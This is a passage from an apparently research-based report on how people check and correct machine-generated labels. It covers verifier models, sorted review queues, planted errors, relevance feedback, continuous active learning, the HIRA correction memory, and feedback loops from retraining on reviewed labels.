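Another approach changes which labels people check. Megagon Labs' *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* summarises a study that Wang and colleagues published in 2024. A language model labels each text and explains its choice. A second model, called a verifier, scores each label using 150 measurements: 70 of the text (such as its readability), 7 of the label (such as the probability the first model assigned it) and 73 of the explanation (such as whether it is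 enough to support the label). People relabel the items with the lowest scores.

The verifier identified wrong labels better than the usual method, which relies on the first model's own probabilities. This agrees with the evidence that those probabilities are often badly calibrated.

Wang and colleagues then varied what participants saw while relabelling, showing them the text alone, the text with the machine label, or the text with both the label and its explanation. One task used sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, and participants decided whether one sentence followed from the other. They were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. On the other task, deciding what position a text takes on an issue, the three groups did not differ significantly.

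When the machine label was right, people were more accurate the more help they received. When it was wrong, seeing it made them less accurate, and adding the explanation had no further effect. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects.

A good verifier fills the reviewers' queue with wrong labels, and wrong labels are the ones that do harm when reviewers see them. An office that uses a verifier might therefore do better to hide the labels on the items it sends to reviewers, but the study did not test hiding labels on a verifier's queue.

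*AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation that points to the sentence or table cell behind a label might meet that condition. A paragraph arguing that a quotation expresses mistrust probably wouldn't, because the reviewer still has to judge the quotation.

### Putting the likely errors first

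In Brunello and colleagues' audit of logic translations, the language model's judgments also set the order of review. The queue began with outputs the software could not read, then items the model was uncertain about, then those it judged incorrect, and finally those it judged correct.

The table shows how much of each dataset a reviewer had to check before 90% of it was right. The second dataset, MALLS, contains translations written by GPT-4. In a sample of 100, 42 were wrong.

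| Order of review | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original translations, random order | 76% | 76% |
| New translations by a model, random order | 61% | 29% |
| Model's judgments and replacements, likely errors first | 20% | 5% |

New translations alone reduced the work, especially on MALLS, and sorting the queue reduced it much further. Brunello and colleagues also tried discarding the original translations and having the model judge its own new ones, but this worked less well than starting from the originals. The model judged about half of the items correct, and more than 97% of those judgments were right, so a reviewer could stop before reaching these items and leave few errors.

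The procedure can damage data that is already good. When applied to 213 student translations that were all correct, it made as many as 5% of them wrong. In an office whose labels are 97% accurate, introducing errors at a rate of 5% would more than double the number of errors before anyone reviewed the labels.

In the ordering test, Brunello and colleagues simulated a reviewer who immediately corrected every wrong item. The test therefore shows that the model can sort translations, but it didn't measure whether people would fix them. A real reviewer who checked every original FOLIO translation and caught half of the wrong ones would still leave about 21% of all the translations wrong.

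### Queues with too much of one thing

Sorting also changes the mix of items that reviewers see, which can affect their accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three methods for passing items to people. On chest X-rays, the methods were set to pass on about 10% of the images, but they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, a condition found in about 3% of the training images.

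In a later experiment, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without machine labels or feedback. Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the queue, depending on the version. People did worse on the more common kind, whereas the low-prevalence effect predicts more mistakes on the rare kind. They labelled 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when smooth galaxies made up 90% of the queue, 72% when they made up half of it and 79% when they made up 10%.

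Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times. In the lopsided queues, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. Telling reviewers that a queue may be lopsided might help, but the experiment did not include such a warning.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the usual pattern on images of white blood cells. Students who knew that 10% of the images showed cancerous cells missed 51% of those cells. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people give. These results may differ from the galaxy results because only the students knew the proportion in advance.

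### Items with known answers

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy with 290 people on a commercial platform for labelling medical images. For one third of the images, the platform told people the right answer after each one. The other two thirds had no feedback, and 20% of them showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the images with feedback also showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback. Raising the share among the images with feedback to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms, which made the two kinds of error much more even. It also raised the overall share of images showing cancerous cells from 20% to 30%.

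Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped as well. With 20% cancerous cells among the known images, combining nine yes-or-no answers per image missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probability judgments missed fewer, and correcting the probabilities afterwards reduced the misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of the healthy cells. The correction uses the formula

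ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β

where *p* is the original probability, *f* is the corrected one, and α and β are numbers that make the judgments on the known images match the right answers as closely as possible. If α and β were both 1, for example, an average judgment of 30% would become 54%, and the image would count as cancerous.

Offices that review machine labels could similarly mix deliberately wrong labels into the queue. This would probably help reviewers catch more of the rare errors, but that is a guess because nobody in these experiments saw a machine label.

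Planted errors also measure whether a reviewer is paying attention. This use needs no trial to justify it, but it does need enough planted errors to give a precise estimate. With 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A reviewer who checks 500 labels a day, of which 2% are planted errors, would take five days to see 50.

The result also depends on which errors the office plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. An office that planted only blatant errors would overestimate how many subtle ones its reviewers catch.

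Warnings and information take less effort than planted errors, but the evidence for them is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been told that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. However, people can notice some errors without correcting most of them, and Akter's analysts shifted towards the model's labels almost as much after a warning as without one.

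Telling reviewers the true error rate could lead them to check less when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a draft would take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. A person who weighed time and errors the same way would be right to skip some checks on a very accurate model's output. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a related analysis by Bastani and Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The small bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment made no meaningful difference.

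### A second reviewer and an adjudicator

When two people check each item and a third settles their disagreements, one reviewer's lapses are less likely to reach the stored data. The evidence for this comes mostly from audits such as Harris and French's, not from trials that randomly assign items to one reviewer or two.

Recent projects use versions that take less work. Brunello and colleagues had two reviewers each correct half of the translations and then check the other's half. In 9.1% of the FOLIO items and 7% of the MALLS items, the reviewers disagreed about whether the original translation was correct, and they settled every case by discussion. If two people reviewed every item and a third decided 9% of them, the work would take about 2.1 times as long as a single review, assuming a decision takes as long as a review.

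Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng discuss an earlier method called VariErr, in which several annotators label each item and explain their choices. In a second round, they read all the explanations and judge whether each is valid. A label counts as an error if none of its explanations is judged valid. This can preserve a minority label that a majority vote would delete, but Zuo and colleagues consider two rounds of human work costly and propose using explanations written by language models instead.

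### Written critiques by a second model

A second model can also describe possible errors and leave the decision to a person. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with a model trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

Newer models can find many errors, but their performance varies widely. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30. The test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the errors people would have fixed after reading the critiques.

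The missing false-alarm rate matters here too. Suppose a critic comments on 70% of a model's wrong labels and 10% of its correct ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, the critic would write 700 useful comments and 900 mistaken ones. Reviewers who found that most comments were mistaken might start to ignore them, and reviewers who trusted every comment would make 900 correct labels wrong.

Presenting a system's work more clearly may not make people more accurate either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The existing display listed every step the agent took, and participants using it missed small errors with large effects. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy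 did not meaningfully improve. In staged review, people who are more confident but no more accurate could be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

### Which changes have controlled evidence

Cognitive forcing, explanations and hiding the label have the best evidence, because researchers compared groups of people who saw machine suggestions in different ways. Hiding the label protects people from wrong suggestions most reliably, but it also removes the help they get from right ones. Changing the mix of items with known answers has also been tested in controlled experiments, but only with people who labelled images without a machine's suggestion. Tests of verifier models, sorted queues and critiques show that software can find errors, but whether people then correct them is mostly unknown. Having reviewers choose from the full list of labels is plausible and easy to set up, but nobody has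 compared it with an approve button. Adjudication has been audited for decades but has had no comparable trial.

An office could run the missing comparison by randomly assigning labels to a screen with an approve button or one with the full list. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%, it would need about 170 wrong labels in each group. If 10% of the machine labels are wrong, each group would need about 1,700 reviews, or 28 hours of work at a minute per review, and more if only a few reviewers take part. Planting extra errors would shorten the trial, but people may change how carefully they check when errors are more common than in their ordinary work.

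## Tests of systems that reuse reviewers' corrections in ranking

Re-ranking systems can apply a reviewer's correction to the next item. Researchers usually test such systems by replaying a stream of documents, feeding in corrections as they go, and measuring accuracy on items set aside for testing. These tests show how much correct feedback improves a ranking, but few include reviewers who make mistakes.

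### Relevance feedback

The idea comes from search engines. In relevance feedback, a user marks some search results as relevant or irrelevant, and the software adjusts the query and searches again. Rocchio published the best-known method in 1965 and again in 1971. It represents the query and each document as a list of numbers, one per term, and calculates

new query = α × old query + β × average of the relevant documents − γ × average of the irrelevant documents

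where α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, give an example with two terms. A query has a weight of 0.7 for "retrieval" and 0.3 for "information", and the user marks as relevant a document with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. If the query and the document count equally, the new query has weights of 0.45 and 0.55, so it will find more documents like the one the user liked.

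A category can replace the query. Suppose software scores articles for the heading Malus (the apple genus) by the word "apple" alone. A reviewer keeps the heading on an article about orchards and removes it from one about smartwatches. Both articles have a weight of 0.6 for "apple". The first also has 0.8 for "orchard", and the second has 0.8 for "watch". With α = 1, β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, the heading's new weights are 1.3 for "apple", 0.6 for "orchard" and −0.2 for "watch". Two new articles with the same weights as these would both have scored 0.6 before the corrections, but now the orchard article scores 1.26 and the smartwatch article 0.62.

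The ranking is right, but the smartwatch article's score has gone up slightly. Many systems also set negative weights to zero, which would raise the score to 0.78. A system that assigns the heading to articles scoring above a fixed cutoff would therefore have to reset the cutoff after the correction.

According to a textbook page by the Stanford NLP Group (2008), positive feedback is much more valuable than negative feedback, and many systems accept only positive feedback. If that also holds for labels, a reviewer who picks the right label improves the ranking more than one who only rejects a wrong label.

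Early tests exaggerated how much feedback improved rankings. Harman, in *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques*, explains that a simple comparison of results before and after feedback usually shows a spectacular improvement. Much of that improvement comes from documents the user has already marked, which might move from ranks 1, 4 and 8 to ranks 1, 2 and 4. Researchers therefore began to remove every document the user had seen before comparing the two rankings. An office that tests its software on items its reviewers have already corrected would overstate the improvement in the same way.

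### Continuous active learning in legal review

In US lawsuits, one side may have to search hundreds of thousands of documents for the few that the other side has requested. In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) simulated this search on eight tasks, using collections of about 290,000 to 1.1 million documents, of which 0.25% to 3.9% were relevant.

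Their preferred method, continuous active learning, starts with a keyword search. A reviewer labels 1,000 of the results as relevant or not. The software trains a simple classifier on those labels and uses it to score every other document. The reviewer then labels the 1,000 highest-scoring documents, the software trains a new classifier on all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats.

This is technically retraining, but it works like a ranking that changes after every batch. Each classifier is used only to choose the next batch and is then discarded, and it never determines a label by itself.

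Cormack and Grossman compared this with two methods that stop training the classifier and then have people review the documents it ranks highest. One method trains on the documents the classifier is least sure about, as triage does, and the other trains on random documents. The table gives total results for all eight tasks.

| Method | Documents reviewed to find 75% of the relevant ones |
|---|---|
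| Continuous active learning | 75,000 |
| Training on uncertain documents, stopped at the best moment | 83,000 |
| Training on uncertain documents, stopped after 5,000 | 163,000 |
| Training on random documents, stopped at the best moment | 365,000 |
| Training on random documents, stopped after 5,000 | 1,154,000 |

Training on uncertain documents performs nearly as well only if someone knows when to stop training, and in practice nobody does. On one task, stopping after 5,000 documents led to 42,000 reviews in total, compared with 12,000 at the best stopping point.

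The choice of starting documents can greatly affect how many reviews continuous active learning needs. On the task where only 0.25% of documents were relevant, a random starting set of 1,000 contained just two relevant ones, and the method needed 637,000 reviews instead of 6,000. Grossman and Cormack quote a US court's opinion in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) that the starting set is "much less significant" with this method, which seems right for seven of the eight tasks.

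The simulated reviewer made mistakes because its answers came from earlier human reviews. On one task, only 31% of the documents it marked as relevant were relevant according to the gold labels. The method still found 75% of the relevant documents after 11,000 reviews in a collection of 1.1 million documents. Ranking can therefore work despite many wrong labels, at least when the reviewer marks too much as relevant.

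Cormack and Grossman counted a relevant document as found once the reviewer had seen it, even if the reviewer then marked it as irrelevant. On another task, the reviewer recognised 84% of the relevant documents. If the misses were spread evenly, a reviewer shown 75% of the relevant documents would recognise only about 63% of the total. The simulated reviewer also gave the same answer whatever the order of the documents, so the test leaves out fatigue and the effect of knowing that the software ranked a document highly.

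### Knowing when to stop

Continuous active learning removes the need to decide when to stop training, but not when to stop reviewing. Cormack and Grossman left the question of when to stop reviewing to later research. They noted that relevant documents become rarer as the review goes on, which helps lawyers judge whether further reading is worth the cost.

When relevant documents are rare, checking a random sample of the unread documents gives only an imprecise estimate of how many relevant ones remain. Suppose reviewers have read 11,000 of 500,000 documents and found 4,500 relevant ones. They then read 1,000 random documents from the rest and find three that are relevant. At that rate, about 1,470 remain, so the reviewers have found about 75% of the total. But with only three in the sample, the true number remaining could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 4,300, so they may have found as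 little as 51% or as much as 94%.

Newer methods try to estimate this from the ranking or learn when to stop. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam, 2025) trained a single model that can aim for different shares of the relevant documents, and it compared well with several other methods on six benchmark datasets. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes dropping such targets and weighing the cost of further reading against the value of a better decision at the end. In a medical review, for example, reading more studies has little value if they would not change the choice of treatment.

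An office that first reviews the labels most likely to be wrong has the same problem when it decides how many labels to leave unchecked.

### How HIRA routes a document

*HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) presents a system that sorts trade-finance documents, such as invoices and certificates, into 80 categories, some so similar that their documents differ only in a few phrases or one stamped clause. The documents cannot leave the organisation's own computers. Because any update to a model's weights needs approval from risk and legal staff, which can take weeks, HIRA learns from corrections without changing any model.

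For each new document, the system searches a store of labelled past documents in three ways. It compares exact words, the meaning of the text and the appearance of the page. Each search produces a ranked list, and the system combines the lists with the formula

score of a past document = sum over the three lists of (list weight) / (10 + rank in that list)

If the lists count equally, a past document that ranks first, second and fourth scores 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/14, or about 0.25. One that ranks first in one list and is missing from the others scores about 0.09. Past documents that resemble the new one in several ways therefore count most.

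The system multiplies each score by a weight stored with the past document. This weight is 1 for the documents the system started with. The system then adds up the results for each category and divides each sum by the total. It accepts the leading category if its share is at least 67.5%, which this report calls the search threshold.

Otherwise, a language model running on the organisation's own hardware checks the document. It receives the text, the most similar past documents, descriptions of the categories, and words that distinguish pairs of categories the system often confuses. It returns a label, a confidence level and a reason. The system accepts the label only if the confidence reaches the verifier threshold of 0.95 and one of the similar past documents has the same label. A person reviews all other documents.

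Tian and colleagues found that small language models asked for a numerical confidence kept returning 0.950, the threshold itself. They fixed this by having the model choose from an ordered list of confidence levels. The verifier threshold affected the reviewers' workload far more than the search threshold did. On a public benchmark, raising the verifier threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 increased corrections from 265 to 518, while raising the search threshold to 0.85 increased them only to 298.

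### Two updates for each correction

When a person labels a document, the system adds it to the store with a weight that depends on how wrong the search was. The margin *m* is the right category's share minus the largest share of any other category, and

weight = exp(−*m* / 0.1), with a minimum of 0.1 and a maximum of 10

If the right category had 30% and a wrong one had 50%, the margin is −0.2 and the weight is 7.4. If the right category led by 20 percentage points instead, the margin is +0.2 and the weight is 0.14. The first correction, which is more surprising, counts about 55 times as much as the second. The weight reaches its cap of 10 when the right category trails by 23 percentage points.

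Weights also shrink as later corrections arrive, and the system deletes documents whose weight falls below 0.1. This stops outdated templates from influencing new labels. If the rule works exactly as described, a document whose correct category led by more than 23 points enters at 0.1 and is deleted almost at once, so easy confirmations have almost no lasting effect.

The other update counts how often the system confuses each pair of categories. The estimated chance that the right category is *j* when the system's first choice is *i* is

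(times *j* was right when the system chose *i* + 0.1) / (times the system chose *i* + 0.1 × number of categories)

The added terms keep the estimate low when there are few cases. With 80 categories, 5 confusions in 20 cases give 5.1 / 28, or 0.18. This is above the cutoff of 0.15, so the system expands the language model's instructions with words that distinguish the two categories. Four confusions in 20 cases give 0.146, just below the cutoff. Two confusions in two cases give 0.21, so a pair can still qualify on very little evidence. With ten categories, as in the public benchmark, a single confusion in five cases is enough to exceed the cutoff.

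These counts come only from documents that people corrected. If the system often confuses two categories but is confident both times, neither update happens.

### What the corrections added

HIRA started with 648 labelled documents and then processed 30,233 new ones. It sent 1,945 of these (6.4%) to a single reviewer, who took about six working days. The paper's abstract reports that macro-F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but 0.62 is the language model's score alone. HIRA already scored 0.79 on the 1,714 test documents before it received any corrections.

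| Corrections | Macro-F1 | F1 for common categories | F1 for medium categories | F1 for rare categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.792 | 0.950 | 0.836 | 0.695 |
| 200 | 0.810 | 0.965 | 0.848 | 0.687 |
| 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.667 |
| 1,945 | 0.855 | 0.976 | 0.904 | 0.701 |

The corrections therefore account for about a quarter of the total gain, and the rest comes from combining search with the language model. Most of the corrections' benefit came from the first 1,000. The last 945 added 0.010, not much more than the 0.006 spread between three runs of the finished system. The 38 rarest categories hardly improved, perhaps because few of their documents reached the reviewer.

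The share of documents sent to the reviewer fell from about 19% at the start to 6% at the end. A shorter queue saves work, but it could also mean that the system had become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the final test, 7.3% of the system's own labels were wrong. Even if every document in the queue had been mislabeled, at least 1% of all labels would have been wrong and unreviewed, and the real figure is probably several times higher.

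The public benchmark, a corrected version of the Tobacco-3482 collection, has ten categories, such as letters, memos and emails. Tian and colleagues compared HIRA with several alternatives on 279 test documents. One alternative, DiT, is a much smaller model that classifies page images, and they trained it on the same labels that HIRA received.

| System | Human labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0 | 0.768 |
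| Combined search alone | 100 | 0.774 |
| DiT | 100 | 0.819 |
| HIRA before corrections | 100 | 0.882 |
| HIRA's search with corrections, no language model | 618 | 0.914 |
| DiT | 618 | 0.919 |
| HIRA with corrections | 618 | 0.942 |
| HIRA with every document in the stream labelled | 2,186 | 0.942 |

Correcting the search memory scored almost the same as retraining a small model with the same labels. HIRA's lead comes from adding the language model, so the result does not show that memory updates beat retraining. The lead is also small, as HIRA labelled about four more test documents correctly than DiT.

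Weighting the corrections by margin, instead of giving each a weight of 1, raised the search's score from 0.886 to 0.914, also a difference of about four documents. Tian and colleagues did not test equal weights with the language model switched on, so the formula's contribution to the whole system is unknown.

More corrections did not always help. Tian and colleagues tried four combinations of thresholds and decay rates. In three of them, the score peaked after 200 or 400 corrections and was 0.002 to 0.018 lower at the end. These drops amount to a handful of test documents and could be due to chance. Tian and colleagues chose the combination with the best final score on the test set, so 0.942 is slightly optimistic, although the same settings then worked on the trade-finance documents without further tuning.

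### When the reviewer is wrong

The paper doesn't test wrong corrections, but its formulas show what effect one would have. Suppose the search gives the right category 60% and another category 20%. The language model is unsure, so the document goes to a reviewer, who wrongly picks the other category. The margin is −0.4, and the document enters the store with the maximum weight of 10, which is 100 times the weight of 0.1 it would have had if the reviewer had confirmed the right category.

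The formula treats a surprising correction as especially informative, and it often is. But surprising corrections are also the most likely to be mistakes, because the labels they replace were probably right. With the earlier example's catch rate of 50% and spoil rate of 2%, 14% of the reviewers' changes are mistakes if the software's first choice is right 80% of the time, and 43% are if it is right 95% of the time.

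One bad entry can then mislabel later documents without anyone seeing them. Suppose a similar document arrives, and in all three searches the wrongly labelled document ranks first and four correctly labelled documents rank second to fifth. The wrong category gets a 75% share, which is above the search threshold, so the system accepts it without consulting the language model or a person. If the wrongly labelled document had a weight of 1, its category would get 23%. Tian and colleagues introduced the cap to keep a single wrong correction from dominating, but in this example it would take seven correctly labelled documents to bring the wrong category's share below the threshold. Many categories started with about eight documents, and some with fewer.

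Undercorrection, which is common, does much less harm under this formula. If the reviewer accepts a wrong category that leads by 40 points, the document enters with a weight of 0.1 and has almost no influence. A simple safeguard against mistaken changes would be to independently verify every label about to enter with a weight near the cap, but nobody has tested this.

### Filtering out unreliable reviewers

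If some reviewers make more mistakes than others, the software could learn to ignore their labels. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, simulated this at JPMorgan with a simple text classifier that they retrained in stages. Each document went to only one of five simulated reviewers, so no majority vote was possible. Some reviewers always gave the right label, some answered at random, and some were confused, consistently using one category where another was right.

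The software gave each reviewer a trust score, which was the share of the reviewer's labels that matched the classifier's. It ignored reviewers who scored below a cutoff, which was a fixed 0.3 in one version and the group's average score in the other.

A single random reviewer among five did almost no harm even without the filter, because random errors have no consistent direction. One confused reviewer did substantial harm, because the classifier kept learning the same mistake. Filtering by the average score removed this harm completely on a set of news articles. On a set of emails it helped less, and it occasionally did worse than trusting every reviewer. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early errors made it disagree with reliable reviewers, whose scores then fell below the average. The software then ignored these reviewers and could no longer learn from them, so it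 could keep ignoring them.

The trust score measures agreement with the software, but the most useful reviewers disagree when the software is wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who always gives the right label scores 80%, while one who approves everything without looking scores 100%. In a team of four such approvers and one perfect reviewer, the average is 96%. The perfect reviewer falls below it, so the software ignores the only person who corrects its errors.

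In staged review, anchoring pulls reviewers towards the software's answer, and under a score based on agreement, those who follow it most score highest. Lockhart and colleagues did not face this problem because their simulated reviewers answered without seeing the machine label. The average cutoff is also flawed because, in a team of equally good reviewers, chance alone puts about half of them below the average.

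Comparing reviewers with one another doesn't solve the problem either. In the death-certificate audit, the independent expert sometimes sided with the one coder whom two others had outvoted. A fairer measure would use items with known answers, or a blind second check by an expert. Reviewers who handle unusual documents would need test items of the same kind, because they will disagree with the software more often than colleagues with easy cases.

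Lockhart and colleagues also suggest talking to reviewers who get low scores. A reviewer who has misread a category's definition could then get an explanation. The conversation might also reveal that the software has the definition wrong, which a filter would hide.

### Memory updates compared with retraining

The main alternative to a memory like HIRA's is to retrain the model on a growing set of labels. *LP Mining with LP2Graph* (Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber, 2026) describes such a loop for classifying published optimisation models, which are mathematical descriptions of planning problems such as rerouting trains after a disruption. Written rules label the clear cases, and a classifier trains on those labels. The system automatically accepts high-confidence predictions unless they conflict with a rule. A person reviews low-confidence predictions and any that conflict with a rule, and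 the rest wait for the next round. The system then adds all accepted labels to the training set and retrains the classifier, repeating the loop until few new labels appear.

Maurischat and colleagues' classifier learns from its own unreviewed predictions as well as from people's corrections, whereas HIRA stores only documents that a person has labelled. They recognise that such a loop can amplify errors over time, so they plan to test the classifier on a fixed set of human-labelled items after every round and return to an earlier version if accuracy falls. They have not yet reported any results, so there is no evidence yet that their retraining works.

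HIRA can use a correction on the next document, whereas a regulated organisation takes weeks to approve a new model. Computing time explains little of the difference, because a simple classifier also trains quickly. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman's software trained 100 classifiers, and scored the whole collection after each one, in a few hours.

HIRA's main practical advantage is that it avoids that approval, but this also removes a safeguard. The 1,945 corrections changed many later labels and reduced the share of documents that people saw by two thirds. Approval exists to examine changes like these, whether they come from new weights or new entries in a store. An organisation could periodically freeze the store and test it on a fixed set of gold labels before using it, much as Tian and colleagues did to measure progress. That would take far less time than a full approval, but corrections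 would no longer take effect at once.

A memory leaves a clearer audit trail than a retrained classifier because the system can list the past documents that led to a label, so a reviewer can check them. A retrained classifier can't do this, so its records have to show which data and which version produced each label. Maurischat and colleagues plan to store each label's source and confidence, along with the versions of the rules, classifier and data in use at the time. These records help trace where a label came from, but they don't explain why the classifier chose it.

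A wrong entry in a memory is also easier to undo, because once someone deletes it, the next search will ignore it. With a retrained model, the organisation has to remove the label and train again, or return to an earlier version and lose everything the model learned since. Even after an entry is deleted, though, the confusion counts, the distinguishing words and any labels the system accepted while the entry was in the store may still reflect the mistake. To find those labels, the system needs a record of which past documents influenced each decision.

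Reversing a change helps only if someone notices the harm. In *ProbeScout*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an image-search tool in which feedback changes the weights of a set of fixed scorers. They measured average precision, which is high when the relevant images appear near the top. After each participant spent ten minutes on each task, it rose from 83.2% to 85.2% on average across 17 tasks, but it fell on two of them. When participants gave feedback only on the top results, the average was 82.8%, slightly worse than with no feedback.

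In one session, a participant looking for pictures of sheep-shearing added a single image, and precision on a fixed validation set fell from 95.7% to 92.9%. The participant undid the update, removed the image and carried on. Nothing about the image had looked wrong, so without the validation set the participant would probably have kept it. The labels in that set came from a model, and human gold labels would make a stronger check.

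Re-ranking is limited by what the fixed models can distinguish. If HIRA's three searches cannot separate two kinds of certificate, more past examples of each will not help much, and the language model has to find the difference in the text. Retraining can teach a model to use a feature it previously ignored, but it usually needs more examples. An organisation could do both, using the memory to apply corrections immediately and occasionally retraining on labels that people have rechecked.

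## Models and simulations of retraining on reviewed labels

Retraining uses every stored label, including the machine errors that reviewers left in place. Whether the next model repeats those errors depends on how many there are and how they are spread across the items. Almost all the evidence on this comes from calculations and simulations, which can show how retraining on reviewed labels goes wrong but not how often it does in practice.

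### Scattered and repeated mistakes

Suppose 1,000 training articles mention apples, 200 of these are about smartwatches, and 200 of the 1,000 have the wrong label for the heading Malus. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about 40 smartwatch articles have the wrong label and 160 the right one. A classifier that learns the usual label for each kind of article will still learn the right one. If all 200 mistakes are on the smartwatch articles, the classifier will learn to assign Malus to articles about smartwatches.

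A simulation with hospital records shows the same difference. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) used a model to predict which intensive-care patients would die, and let some of its false alarms enter the training data as real deaths. In one version, the model gave false alarms for 20% of survivors, and a random half of these became labels. In another, a stricter threshold cut false alarms to 10% by removing only the borderline ones, and all the rest, including every confident error, became labels. Both versions had about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model deteriorated considerably less in the first version.

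Scattered errors can still cause harm, because a flexible model can memorise them. When 20% of survivors got false alarms, networks with several layers deteriorated much faster than a simple classifier. Standard methods that discourage memorisation substantially slowed the decline.

### When a new model relearns an old error

Suppose the old model mislabels every item that follows some pattern, and reviewers correct a share *c* of them. The new model trains on the reviewed labels and gives each pattern the label that most of its examples have. It learns the right label if *c* is above 50%, but below that it repeats the old model's error, and the next round of review starts with the same errors.

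The detection rates that Beck and colleagues measured fall on either side of this threshold. Reviewers corrected 82% of mistyped digits, so one round of retraining would remove that error. Rule-breaking values would remain after any number of rounds if reviewers kept correcting only 31% of them. A majority vote of three independent reviewers would lower the share of rule-breaking values corrected to 23%.

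This calculation assumes that

- the new model can recognise the pattern;
- every correction gives the same right label;
- the correction rate stays constant;
- the training set has no other examples of the pattern.

Corrections spread across several labels are less effective. If reviewers change 60% of the wrong labels but split them evenly among three alternatives, the machine's label still has the most examples, with 40%.

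Older labels that people made without the model can restore the correct pattern. At a 31% correction rate, 1,000 reviewed labels contain 690 wrong ones and 310 right ones, so adding more than 380 older correct labels would put correct labels in the majority. This is a reason to keep old training data. In the hospital simulation and a similar one on predicting incomes, frequent updates did little extra damage when the original data stayed in the training set, but much more when each update used only a recent window of data.

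A model that samples its answers may reproduce the proportions in its training data instead of always giving the majority label. A pattern with 69% wrong labels in training would then get the wrong label 69% of the time, and reviewers would have fewer errors to correct in the next round. The table shows the share of the pattern that each kind of model gets wrong, assuming that reviewers never change a right label to a wrong one.

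| Retraining rounds | Majority model, 31% corrected | Majority model, 82% corrected | Proportional model, 31% corrected | Proportional model, 82% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 69% | 18% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 48% | 3% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 33% | 1% |

If reviewers also change a share *s* of the right labels to wrong ones, the proportional model's error rate settles at *s* / (*c* + *s*), the break-even point for review. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) reached a similar conclusion from experiments with images and language. Retraining a model on its own outputs could make it more useful while amplifying its biases, but models that behaved as if they sampled their answers were often better calibrated and more stable. However, a sampling model labels some items wrongly even when it has identified the most likely answer.

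### Rejecting labels instead of correcting them

Some systems drop rejected labels from the training data without replacing them. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when this is enough. With two categories and unlimited data, the new model learns the right labels if the old model's error rate is below

breakdown point = 1 / (1 + *ψ* / *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of right labels that the check keeps and *ψ* is the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Above that rate, the new model learns the opposite of the truth. The formula is another version of the majority rule, since it gives the error rate at which the kept labels are half right and half wrong.

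With no check, the breakdown point is 50%. It rises to 66% if reviewers keep 98% of the right labels and half of the wrong ones, and to 100% if they also correct the wrong labels they catch. Correction matters most for a pattern that the old model always gets wrong, because rejection leaves only wrong labels or none. An office that retrains should therefore ask reviewers for the right label, even though having to type it discourages some corrections.

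### Errors that triage never returns

Under triage, reviewers catch no errors in the items they don't see. Suppose the model puts the heading Malus on smartwatch articles with a confidence of 0.97, and reviewers see only labels below 0.9. All of those wrong labels enter the training data, however good the reviewers are. If reviewers see some of the items with a given error, the share corrected is the share reviewed times the catch rate. Reviewers who catch 82% of the wrong labels they see would need to see more than 61% of them to correct most of them.

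Leaving out the unreviewed labels doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining training data has no examples of the pattern. That data is also a poor test of the model, since it contains only items the old model found difficult.

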